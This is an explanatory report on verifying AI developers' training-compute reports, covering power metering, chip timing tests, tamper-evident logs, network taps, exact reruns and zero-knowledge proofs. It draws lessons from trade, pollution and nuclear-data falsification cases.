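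A verifier can also take measurements outside the chip. It could record everything that enters and leaves a data center, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes, or measure power where electricity enters the computer.

### Comparing reported power with a meter

In a small comparison of this kind, Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer with one AI chip to a consumer smart plug and ran 49 workloads, including one in which the chip was idle. They collected 13,571 pairs of readings, each with one from the chip and one from the plug. The two readings in a pair were typically less than a tenth of a second apart, so the researchers could match them by time alone.

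For the 13 workloads that weren't disguised, the relationship was approximately:

power at the wall = 0.97 × power reported by the chip + 76 watts

The 76 watts went to the rest of the computer. The slope of 0.97 means that for every additional 100 watts the chip reported using, the plug typically measured another 97. That's close, although a slope slightly above 1 would be more natural, because a computer's power supply loses some electricity as heat. Individual readings agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.90 and a typical error of 38 watts in the formula's predictions. When the chip reported 300 watts, the formula would predict 367 at the plug, so a 38-watt error would be about 10%.

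Agreement was worse across the full set of 49 workloads. The slope rose to 1.50 and the typical error to 62 watts, largely because some of the disguised workloads made heavy use of the computer's main processor, whose power the plug measured but the chip's readings didn't include. In those workloads, the rest of the computer used 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 in ordinary AI and scientific work. The researchers conclude that adding a power meter would catch some disguised training that chip readings miss.

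Nobody altered either record, so the experiment doesn't show how well a meter would expose false readings, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a chip drew 300 watts and someone changed its reported power to 200. The verifier would expect about 270 watts at the wall and measure about 367. That 97-watt gap is about two and a half times the typical error for ordinary workloads, so it would be noticeable, especially if it lasted for hours. But heavy use of the main processor could produce a gap at least as large without any false readings, so a verifier would need to measure the processor separately before accusing anyone of altering the record.

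AI servers in large data centers often contain eight chips, which use most of the server's power, so the rest of the server matters less when comparing chip and power measurements. A meter for the whole building would be too coarse for this comparison. Meters on individual servers or racks would work better, as long as the developer didn't control them.

### Measuring chips without trusting them

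Monfared and colleagues assume the verifier can't trust the host computer or the chip. The verifier sends the chip a problem to solve, then checks the answer and how long it took, instead of relying on the power draw the chip reports. A chip that is busy with other work should take longer.

The tests used three kinds of timed problem. One was a search for a number that meets a random condition, another was a long chain of steps that the chip can't do in parallel, and the third was matrix multiplication, which uses the same specialized circuits as most AI work. All three slowed down when the chip was also running a language model. The matrix problem showed the clearest slowdown with models that used those circuits heavily.

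A fourth test checks what is in the chip's memory. The verifier first fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory, most of the total, with random data. At unpredictable times, it asks a question that the chip can answer only by reading that data. The answer takes more than 350 milliseconds longer if the chip has to fetch the data from the host computer than if the data is still in the chip's memory, a difference that was easy to see over 550 measurements. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter model, the memory didn't have enough room for both the model and the data, and the answers came noticeably late.

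The timed problems run continuously, so they use extra power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test uses very little power but occupies most of the memory. That would seriously burden a chip in normal use, but it might be acceptable for a chip that is supposed to be idle. Checking idle chips would be useful because the compute-accounting example depended on confirming that 49 million chip-hours were idle.

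The evidence for these tests is still much weaker than for the training detector. The experiments used T4 and H100 chips running inference, not training, so they show that a chip is busy but not what it is doing. Monfared and colleagues don't set alarm thresholds or give false-positive and false-negative rates, so a verifier can't repeat the base-rate calculation here. They describe the measurements as statistical indicators, not proof.

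Another system, sept-usc's *Wave*, which Xu and colleagues presented in 2026, checks the size of a model that is answering requests, using detailed counts of the chip's activity during each small calculation. Its code includes tests on three types of Nvidia chip, with claimed model sizes 25% above or below the true size. Size is an input to the parameter-based FLOP formula, so a similar check might help a verifier test that part of a compute report, but it would not confirm the number of training tokens.

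Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave is 87–93% accurate but adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. That rules out continuous monitoring, though short spot checks might still be practical. Wave's accuracy isn't comparable with the training detector's 98.2%, because the two methods are used to determine different things.

### From eight chips to 100,000

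The largest test of the training detector used eight chips in one machine. The whole study covered about 117 chip-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips uses in about four seconds. The average run used only five minutes of chip time, while a large training run can last for months.

A months-long run includes hardware failures, restarts, evaluations and changes of method. Newer training methods may also look like inference when they generate text for long stretches. Such stretches are common in reinforcement learning, but the study's list of training runs has no category for it. The study also leaves out inference for many users at once, which may well be the largest source of false alarms in a real data center. The 3.06% rate could be much too low or too high for that kind of work.

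Chips in different machines communicate over a different kind of network from chips in the same machine, and the study didn't test communication between machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because it requires so much communication. They also cite a 2023 study of Microsoft's cloud data centers that found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference. This is useful evidence from a much larger system, but it covers ordinary workloads rather than disguised ones. Other gaps are easier to fill. Rahman and Tajdari's tests covered only Nvidia chips released since 2020, and the disguises used standard AI software rather than custom low-level code.

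A larger cluster would also produce far more false alarms unless the verifier combined the results. If 100,000 chips ran only inference, they would produce 288 million thirty-second stretches a day, and at a 3.06% error rate the detector would wrongly flag nearly 9 million of them. Combining the results for all the chips in a job would remove most of these errors if the errors were independent. But chips in the same job do similar work at the same time, so the detector could easily be wrong about all of them together. A test on eight chips provides little evidence of how often that would happen.

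Publicly funded computing centers could provide some of the missing data. One proposal is that they publish telemetry from real training and inference runs, labeled with what the chips were doing, and develop a common standard for what to measure. Switzerland's Alps system, with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, is a plausible place to start, because researchers used it to train the open model Apertus and have less to keep secret than a commercial developer. A shared archive would let researchers compare detectors on the same data and measure how much honest records vary at a realistic scale.

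The proposal has weaknesses as a form of oversight. The centers that volunteer would be the ones regulators worry about least, and operators could still forge the readings they publish. A commercial developer might also join and then claim that no further verification was needed. Publishing the data carries some risk because anyone could use it to build a similar detector and test disguises against it. The detector did worst against disguises designed by people who could study it. These drawbacks seem acceptable for measuring unintentional error, since no labeled readings yet exist from a cluster close to the size the laws address.

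## Records designed to reveal tampering

Cryptography can't prevent someone from editing telemetry or a usage log, but it can make the edit visible.

The basic tool is a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of some data. The record keeper computes it with a hash function and gives it to the verifier early on, without showing the data. Nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint, so when the record keeper later hands over the data, the verifier can use the fingerprint to check that the data hasn't changed. The record keeper should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, the verifier could work out a chip-hour figure by hashing every plausible value until one matched the fingerprint.

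### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, each new log entry gets a fingerprint that covers both the entry and the previous fingerprint. The last fingerprint therefore depends on every entry in the log.

For example, a toy rule could multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new entry, divide the total by 97 and keep the remainder as the new fingerprint. The chain starts from zero, and the entries are a customer's daily chip-hours in thousands.

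| Day | Original entry | Original fingerprint | Entry after alteration | Fingerprint after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 23 | 120 | 23 |
| 2 | 345 | 21 | 145 | 15 |
| 3 | 210 | 66 | 210 | 24 |
| 4 | 180 | 60 | 180 | 57 |

Suppose the cloud provider sends the verifier the fingerprint 60 at the end of day 4, and an insider later changes the entry for day 2. The chain now ends in 57, so the verifier knows that the log has changed. If the provider had sent a fingerprint every day, the verifier could also see that the first altered entry was for day 2.

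The altered log is internally consistent because the insider can recalculate the whole chain. Only the verifier's copy of the old fingerprint exposes the change, so the verifier must receive that copy before anyone has a reason to alter the log and keep it where the insider can't reach it. The toy rule would miss some changes by chance because it has only 97 possible fingerprints, compared with about 10^77 for SHA-256, a widely used hash function.

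A Merkle tree combines fingerprints another way, by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one fingerprint, called the root, covers the whole log. The provider can then prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by showing that entry and about 20 other fingerprints, without showing any other customer's jobs.

### What a commitment can't show

A commitment proves that nobody changed an entry after the provider handed over the fingerprint, but not that the entry was true when the provider made it. If the provider had recorded 145 instead of 345 on day 2, the chain would have ended in 57 from the start, and every later check would have succeeded.

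Commitments therefore restore source independence only against changes made after the provider commits to its log. Suppose a developer decides after a 90-day run to understate its compute. If the provider committed to its log every day, an insider can't alter the log to match the report without the verifier noticing. In the earlier example with three records, a 5% chance that an insider removed a run from two of them raised the chance that all three missed it from 0.001 to about 0.006. If four-fifths of those removals would have come after the commitment, commitments would lower the figure to about 0.002.

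The remaining risk is entries that were false when they were first recorded, including those copied from a false upstream log. Commitments also don't make the fields independent of each other, because chip-hours still depend on the number of chips.

### Readings signed by the chip

Having the chip sign its readings as it produces them would leave less time for alteration. The chip would hold a secret key and use it to attach a signature to each reading, along with a counter that goes up by one each time. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the reading came from that chip and that nobody had changed it after it was signed. A gap in the counter would show that readings were missing.

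This would make the readings independent of the operator, but the verifier would have to trust the chip maker to build an accurate sensor and protect the keys. A regulator may find that acceptable if the developer buys its chips from an unrelated company, but much less so if the developer designs its own, as Google does.

Signed readings from 100,000 chips aren't independent of one another, because the chips may share a design flaw or the maker may lose control of its keys. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, warn that extracting the key from even one protected chip of this kind can remove all the security guarantees.

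Trust is even harder to establish between rival states. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build AI chips that two rival states can both trust. It cites a review of nuclear arms control technology that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. Chips designed for verification would also take an estimated six to ten years to develop, certify and install, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

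### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

A verifier can avoid relying on the chips by using network taps, which copy data from a cable without interrupting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway with such taps on every data link into a cluster.

The gateway hashes the data going in and out and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and must produce it if the verifier later asks what a hash represents. To protect the operator's secrets, a glass splitter on the cable to the verifier gives the operator an exact copy of everything sent. The operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the gateway sent nothing else.

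Network messages also contain fields whose values are partly arbitrary, and someone could hide information in them. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and combine them.

The taps restore source independence more fully than a committed billing log does, because they don't draw on the operator's records at all. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but the verifier must trust whoever installs the taps and checks that no cable or radio link bypasses them. Cankaya and colleagues don't include this physical monitoring in their design.

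They also found a weakness in the data itself. The same AI model can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so a verifier who reruns a request has to tolerate small differences, which could hide information. They estimate that, in the worst case, the outputs of a 200,000-chip cluster could carry about 40 megabits of hidden information per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This hidden channel would largely disappear if the verifier could reproduce every output exactly.

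Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared in April 2026. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans up message fields at that speed, but it was designed for a single trusted owner. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

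### What taps would cost

Taps can also go inside the data center, where they would capture more of the training itself. The table gives cost estimates from Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026).

| Location of the taps | What they record | Estimated cost, as a share of the data center's |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary with the outside world | Requests, answers, file transfers and administration | Under 0.01% |
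| Links between chips and storage | Datasets and saved models | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between chips | Random samples of intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

The boundary figure starts from a unit of 256 chips that produces 385,000 tokens per second when answering requests at full speed. At 250 bytes per token, mostly packaging, that is about 0.77 gigabits per second per unit, or roughly 600 gigabits per second for 200,000 chips. Cankaya's note allows for 100 times as much traffic and still puts the equipment cost at $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data center.

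Even if this estimate were ten times too low, the equipment would still be cheap, but the estimate doesn't include inspectors, guards or the computers that analyze the evidence. The operator would also have to store the traffic or be able to regenerate it exactly. At 600 gigabits per second, the traffic comes to about 6.5 petabytes a day before compression.

Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. This is good evidence that taps can record fast networks reliably. It is weaker evidence that they would work between parties that distrust each other, because the exchange was recording its own network.

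Boundary taps are seriously limited for verifying compute because they record what the chips send out, which may be very little during training. Some clusters of more than 9,000 Google chips have internal connections so extensive that, according to Cankaya, an entire frontier training run could finish without its traffic reaching a tap on the links between clusters. Taps closer to the chips would record more, but many of the shortest connections use copper, and a simple glass splitter can't copy signals from copper. Tapping those connections would need help from equipment makers and at least a year of preparation.

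### Checking random parts of the record

Fingerprints are useful only if someone eventually checks the data behind them. Cankaya's system overview describes how two rival states could do this without showing each other their data:

1. The taps send fingerprints to both sides, which store them.
2. The verifier chooses some fingerprints at random.
3. The operator loads the matching data into isolated computers inside its own building.
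4. Separate computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rerun the work and compare their results.
5. The computers release a short verdict only if they agree.

If the operator can't produce data that matches a fingerprint, it fails the check outright. If the data matches but rerunning the work gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the operator may have made a false claim or the equipment may have malfunctioned. They also investigate if the three computers disagree.

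As with the job records earlier, the number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of records that are false. If 1% are false, 300 reliable checks give the verifier a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance.

These percentages may not apply to compute, because the taps record traffic, and a training run could use a third of the chips while producing a tiny fraction of the traffic. If each check represented an equal amount of chip time, 300 successful checks would be very reassuring, since 1% of the chip-hours available in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster could supply about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold. With traffic records alone, the verifier would still need compute accounting to find out what the chips were doing when they sent nothing. Cankaya includes such accounting as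 a supporting measure but describes the work on it as ongoing.

This design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust, but both sides do have to trust the physical security, including the guards and the inspectors who check the wiring. Cankaya doesn't specify how to set the system up securely.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

A verifier can check training more directly if the developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals and commits to each saved state. The verifier picks two consecutive saved states at random, repeats the training from the first and compares the result with the second.

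Suppose the developer's 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP run had 100,000 equal steps. Rerunning 300 of them would take 1,000 chips about eight days at 40% MFU, and would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false step if 1% were false. This assumes the developer saved the state before each of those steps, which takes a lot of storage. For a model with 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the weights alone at 810 gigabytes per step.

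The harder problem is that an honest rerun often gives a slightly different answer. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of addition matters. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips differ in how they divide up the work, so they add numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example where the same operation produces 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another.

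These differences build up over millions of operations. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image classifier on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same software and random seed. The models had similar accuracy, between 89.9% and 90.7%, but gave different scores for the same image. A verifier could accept near matches, but researchers have shown that early "proof-of-learning" schemes, which did this, could be forged.

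Srivastava and colleagues made the auditor's reruns match the original training run exactly. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the finished model needs, then rounds the results. This removes most of the differences, but two chips can still round in opposite directions when a value is nearly halfway between two options. The trainer logs how it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

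An auditor repeats the whole run and compares Merkle roots with the trainer. If the roots differ, the two sides find the first point of disagreement by comparing their states halfway through the run, then halfway through the part that contains the disagreement, and so on. With 1,024 segments, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge can then repeat only the disputed segment to decide who is right, which also protects the trainer from a false accusation.

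The method gave exact matches across all three chip types, both for the 23-million-parameter image classifier and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. An earlier scheme that compared full weights at every step would have needed over 140 times as much storage. The matches are strong evidence that exact verification can work across different chips, but they don't show that it would be affordable for frontier models, which can have thousands of times as many parameters. The extra precision slows training, and repeating an entire frontier run would cost about as much as the original. The auditor also needs the training data and the model's architecture, so the developer has to trust it with both.

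Later work has tried to avoid the extra precision by reproducing the original chip's rounding. *Hawkeye* aims to let an auditor do this on an ordinary processor. Cankaya reports doing it for inference with a four-billion-parameter model. The operator has to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya also describes Verde, which gets identical inference results from several types of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of operations.

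### Objections to exact reruns

One commenter on the forum version of MIRI's paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, called exact reruns a "stack-wide re-engineering nightmare". A single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would stop a rerun from matching the original, and any update could introduce one. The commenter expected this burden to push both honest and forbidden work onto unmonitored chips.

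Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made its V4 inference code fully deterministic. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training. Figures from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that how practical exact repeatability is for training depends on the setup. It added 1.6% to 8.2% overhead when training a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. But the existing repeatable settings reduce communication speed by 64–89% for one common way of dividing a model among chips.

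Commenters also worried about false alarms. Suppose honest hardware errors spoil one check in 10,000. A verifier that makes 3,000 checks a day would get about two false alarms a week and might start ignoring alarms, including any caused by a real violation. Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical errors first and agreeing in advance on how to escalate an investigation. These steps seem necessary, but they don't yet solve the problem. A rerun can rule out an error in the verifier's own equipment, but if the original chip made the error, the mismatch will remain however often the verifier repeats the check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing silent hardware errors from deliberate changes as an open problem.

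Another commenter said that hidden data centers would defeat the scheme unless it was paired with trusted chip tracking. Cankaya agreed but treated this as a separate problem. Another question was about training across several data centers, where monitored traffic would travel between buildings. Cankaya suggested tapping the links between them at random, but expected future clusters to be large enough that most developers wouldn't need to train this way.

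### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically that a calculation was correct while keeping the inputs secret, so an auditor might not need to see the model or its training data. But these proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, an existing system, took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly, and training requires much more arithmetic than that. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

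Random sampling makes this less of an obstacle. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. These figures are for inference with a fairly small model, but they show that a verifier doesn't need a proof of every calculation.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a similar approach for training. The developer first commits to its training data, starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During the run, the developer adds fingerprints of intermediate results to a hash chain, and network taps record the data passing between servers. After signing the end of the chain, the auditor chooses steps at random. The developer reruns those steps and proves that randomly chosen values from them match the fingerprints and follow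 from the committed procedure. Checking 4,605 values would almost certainly reveal a result with at least 1% of its values wrong.

The taps are essential because the developer produces all the other commitments. Without the taps, the developer could commit to consistent results for a computation that never took place.

A verifier could also use the design to check a compute report directly. Each step's proof would add that step's FLOP to a running total, and the proof would fail if the total exceeded the maximum the developer had declared. The count would come from the committed procedure, so the verifier wouldn't have to guess the model FLOP utilization (MFU). But the total would cover only the steps in that chain, so it would exclude a separate run on other chips.

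The system's designers estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. They haven't built the full system, and the estimate assumes progress on 13 open problems. The verifier would have to trust the mathematics of the proof system, a public checking program and whoever installs the taps. A cheaper version replaces the taps with network cards that sign their own records, so the verifier would have to trust the cards' maker instead.

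The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models like DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their parameters for each token. The biggest technical risk is backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with even a million parameters. They apparently mean a proof of the chips' actual arithmetic, since they also describe a system that proved single fine-tuning steps on a 13-billion-parameter model using simplified numbers. They say the whole protocol would need a redesign if proving backpropagation is impractical.

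## Field evidence from trade, pollution, nuclear and chip-export records

No regulator appears to have compared training-run reports with independent records at any scale. In other fields, researchers and officials have compared records for decades, often when one of the record keepers had a reason to falsify. Their results show roughly how large a falsehood must be for a comparison to reveal it, and how much the outcome depends on who makes the comparison.

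### Imports that went missing between Hong Kong and China

When a Hong Kong company ships goods to mainland China, Hong Kong customs records an export and Chinese customs records an import. The importer pays tax on the value it declares to China, so it saves money by declaring less. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2004) compared the two sets of records product by product to see whether the gap was larger for products with higher taxes.

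The study used figures for 1998, when China kept the same tariffs all year. Of 5,113 product categories, it dropped those with missing figures, those with several tax rates, and those for which Hong Kong almost entirely passed on goods from elsewhere. That left 1,663 products, taxed at 13% to 104% (tariff plus value-added tax). The gap was about 3% larger for each extra percentage point of tax.

The gaps alone would have been misleading. On average, China recorded slightly more than Hong Kong did, whereas evasion would make it record less. Fisman and Wei think this is because Chinese customs counted some goods from Taiwan and elsewhere as Hong Kong's own. Hong Kong sent China more than five times as much in other places' goods as in its own, so even a small share of such mistakes could outweigh the evasion. The gaps also varied widely. For a product whose gap was one standard deviation from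 zero, one side recorded more than seven times as much as the other, and tax rates explained only 2% of the variation.

Mistakes about where goods came from did not hide the pattern, because China charged the same tariff regardless of origin and the mistakes therefore had no reason to follow the tax rate. Two further results make evasion the most plausible explanation. In 1996, the average gap for the highest-taxed kinds of furniture was 64% larger than for the lowest-taxed kinds, and after China introduced a uniform furniture rate in 1997, the difference shrank to about 3%. For products that were fully exempt from tariffs in 1998, a higher official tax rate made almost no difference to the gap.

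Much of the evasion was mislabeling. Within one category of machine tools, China taxed computer-controlled machines at 26.7% and most others at 35% or 37%, so an importer could save money by declaring other machines as computer-controlled. Fisman and Wei found strong evidence of relabeling and some evidence that importers understated the price per unit. After accounting for relabeling, they found no evidence that importers understated the total quantity.

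A developer's records could be wrong in the same way if they list some training as inference or discarded experiments. The total chip-hours would still be right, so compute accounting would show nothing missing. The verifier would have to check what the chips were doing as well as how long they ran.

A regulator might also copy Fisman and Wei's design and test whether reports fall further below cloud logs when developers have more to gain from understating. It would need a measure of that gain that doesn't depend on the reports or the logs, just as Fisman and Wei took each product's tax rate from a published schedule rather than from either customs record. One such measure is whether the developer already had to comply because of an earlier model. Developers have an obvious reason to understate runs just above the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but using the logs to pick out those runs would tend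 to select ones whose logs happened to be too high. The matching reports would then look too low even if everyone was honest.

The small number of training runs is another obstacle. The estimate of 3% had a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,663 products. With 40 equally noisy products, the standard error would be about 4.8 points, and the effect would be too small to detect. The estimate would be twice its standard error only with more than 400 products. Honest compute records should differ by much less than a factor of seven, so a regulator could probably manage with fewer, but it would still learn only that understatement was common and not who was responsible, just as the trade figures don't identify individual dishonest importers.

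### Power plant monitors and a satellite

Researchers are more likely to locate a false record when they can link a physical trace to a particular site. In July 2014, China tightened its limits on sulfur dioxide from coal power plants. In most regions the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic meter, but in heavily polluted and populous "key regions" it fell to 50. Plants measured the emissions from their own chimneys and uploaded the readings every hour.

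Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared these readings with a NASA satellite's measurements of sulfur dioxide in the air. Plant managers can't alter the satellite's data, but the satellite also picks up sulfur dioxide from other nearby sources. So, of the 256 plants they had monitor readings for, they compared only the 35 that each accounted for at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometers.

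The table gives the changes after the deadline in log points, the study's unit. A fall of 51 log points is a decrease of about 40%.

| Region | Plants' own monitors | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Limit cut from 400 to 200 | −32.5 | −20.8 |
| Limit cut from 400 to 50 | −50.9 | +0.4 |

In the regions with the milder limit, the monitor and satellite records broadly agreed, and they matched almost exactly, at about 27 each, when the researchers kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity. In the key regions, the monitors showed a larger improvement and the satellite showed none.

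The result for the key regions rests on 190 of the 901 monthly observations, which suggests only seven or eight plants. If the satellite had recorded the same share of the monitors' decline there as in the other regions, it would have shown a fall of about 33 log points. A fall that large is unlikely, because the 95% interval for the satellite estimate runs from a fall of about 19 log points to a rise of about 20. But the monitors' estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval from a fall of 4 log points to a fall of 98, and a true fall near the lower end would be compatible with the satellite data.

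One possible explanation that doesn't involve altered readings is that plants shifted production to boilers without monitors. Every reading could then be correct while the plant's total was wrong. Karplus and colleagues tested whether other factories nearby had started emitting more and found no sign that they had. About half of the hourly readings in key regions exceeded the new limit just after the deadline, so falsification was not universal.

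Some details point towards misreporting. Plants in key regions had gaps in their data that lasted 19 days on average, and their reported compliance improved substantially afterwards. Plants elsewhere showed little change after such gaps. China's penalties for false data had also historically been lower than its penalties for exceeding the limit, so a manager who expected to exceed it could reduce the likely punishment by falsifying data. A compute-reporting law could create the same incentive if its fines for false figures were smaller than the cost of the duties that true figures would trigger.

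Compute has no equally good physical trace. The satellite measured the same gas that the law limited, but electricity use is only a rough guide to FLOP. Isolated sites are needed here too, because a meter outside a data center is most informative about a developer that is the building's only large user.

The study's method of comparing changes would help a verifier more than its use of a satellite. If a meter always reads 3% low, or an assumed MFU is always too high, the estimated level of compute is wrong, but the error largely cancels out of the change from one period to the next. Comparing changes therefore avoids much of the systematic error that limits the inspector's difference statistic, as long as the error is constant. The method also requires records from before the rules change, which Karplus and colleagues had because the provinces had been publishing monitor data since November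 2013. A regulator planning to require compute figures would benefit from starting to collect meter readings and cloud logs some months before the requirement begins.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A regulator can also send someone to check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The factory traditionally chose and paid the auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and inaccurate auditors could lose their license.

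Auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements at most factories, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment covered 473 factories, and the researchers randomly chose half of them for four changes:

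- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the repeat ones.

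The researchers also sent the engineers to a random sample of the other factories. In 29% of audits there, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often putting it just below the limit. Under the new system, such false reports fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution.

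This experiment is the strongest evidence from any of these fields because it used random assignment and its repeat visits included factories that nobody suspected. The 29% is therefore an estimate of how common false reports were. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, since every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own.

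The AI audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are closer to Gujarat's old system, because developers will hire their own auditors. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, even if it has no financial stake in the developer. A state could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, which would require no new technology.

Gujarat's repeat checks would be harder to copy for AI audits. An audit team there could have up to 15 factories, and if each had a 20% chance of a repeat visit, a team with all 15 had a 96% chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, an auditor with three AI developers as clients would have only a 49% chance, and the regulator would have to repeat about two-thirds of its audits to raise that to 96%. A second auditor can still measure a factory chimney's emissions two weeks later, but a training run may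 have finished months before the first audit, so the second auditor would have to work from committed logs or saved states of the model.

It is also worth checking whether reported compute figures cluster just below the limit, as the factory readings in Gujarat did. Such a cluster would prove less in compute reports, because a developer may lawfully plan a run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under a 10^26 threshold. In Gujarat, repeat measurements distinguished factories that were just under the limit from those that only claimed to be.

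### Copied measurements at Sellafield

Workers can also falsify records that their own company relies on. In the 1990s, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) made plutonium-uranium fuel pellets at Sellafield for customers in Japan, Germany and Switzerland. A laser system measured the diameter of every pellet, and workers then measured a small sample by hand. In September 1999, BNFL told the UK's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, that some of the manual data was false. Workers admitted that they had copied earlier data, according to a European Parliament text (2000).

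Copying is easy to detect with the right test. If each diameter reading can take ten equally likely values, the chance that twenty readings in a row match another twenty is 1 in 10^20. Even after ten million comparisons between different parts of the data, the chance of finding one such match by luck would be about 1 in 10^13. Real diameters cluster around a target, so chance matches would be more likely than this, but a long copied stretch would still stand out. This test, like the one for records that agree too closely, detects agreement that honest measurement wouldn't produce.

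The inspectorate's statisticians analyzed all 392 batches of pellets meant for the Takahama power plant in Japan. They missed at least one false batch, P814, in which a large section of one spreadsheet reappeared at a different position in another. The inspectorate acknowledged that its method could not have found this kind of copying but said the batch didn't invalidate its analysis. Green Action, a Japanese campaign group that opposed the fuel, argued in *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) that the miss undermined the whole investigation. That seems too strong, since the batches the method did flag could still be false, but the miss does make passing the test weak evidence that a batch was genuine.

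The customer, Kansai Electric, used a broader method. It compared the spread of diameters in each manual sample with the automated measurements of all the pellets in the same batch, and picked out 16 batches with especially large differences. Some samples had peaks that didn't appear in the full data. This comparison doesn't require guessing how someone falsified the sample, so it can catch methods the investigator hasn't thought of. It can also flag batches whose data weren't falsified because, as the inspectorate pointed out, the manual check was a different kind of measurement and might not always give the same result.

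A minister told Parliament that the fuel would be safe to use and stressed that the false data came from a secondary check, made after automated checks on every pellet (Hansard, 2000). However, BNFL also ran the automated system, so its data weren't an independent record. Green Action reported that the system took all three of its readings within a 2-millimeter band around the middle of a 13-millimeter pellet, instead of along its whole length, and that the inspectorate hadn't known this. *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry*, a later academic paper, describes some of the pellets shipped to Japan as being of unknown mass and quality.

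The amount of detail matters most in compute records. A verifier could search second-by-second telemetry for copied stretches anywhere in the file, but it couldn't do this with a single compute total, so it should ask for raw readings as well as summaries. Training repeats similar steps thousands of times, but two stretches of genuine power readings would rarely match to the last digit.

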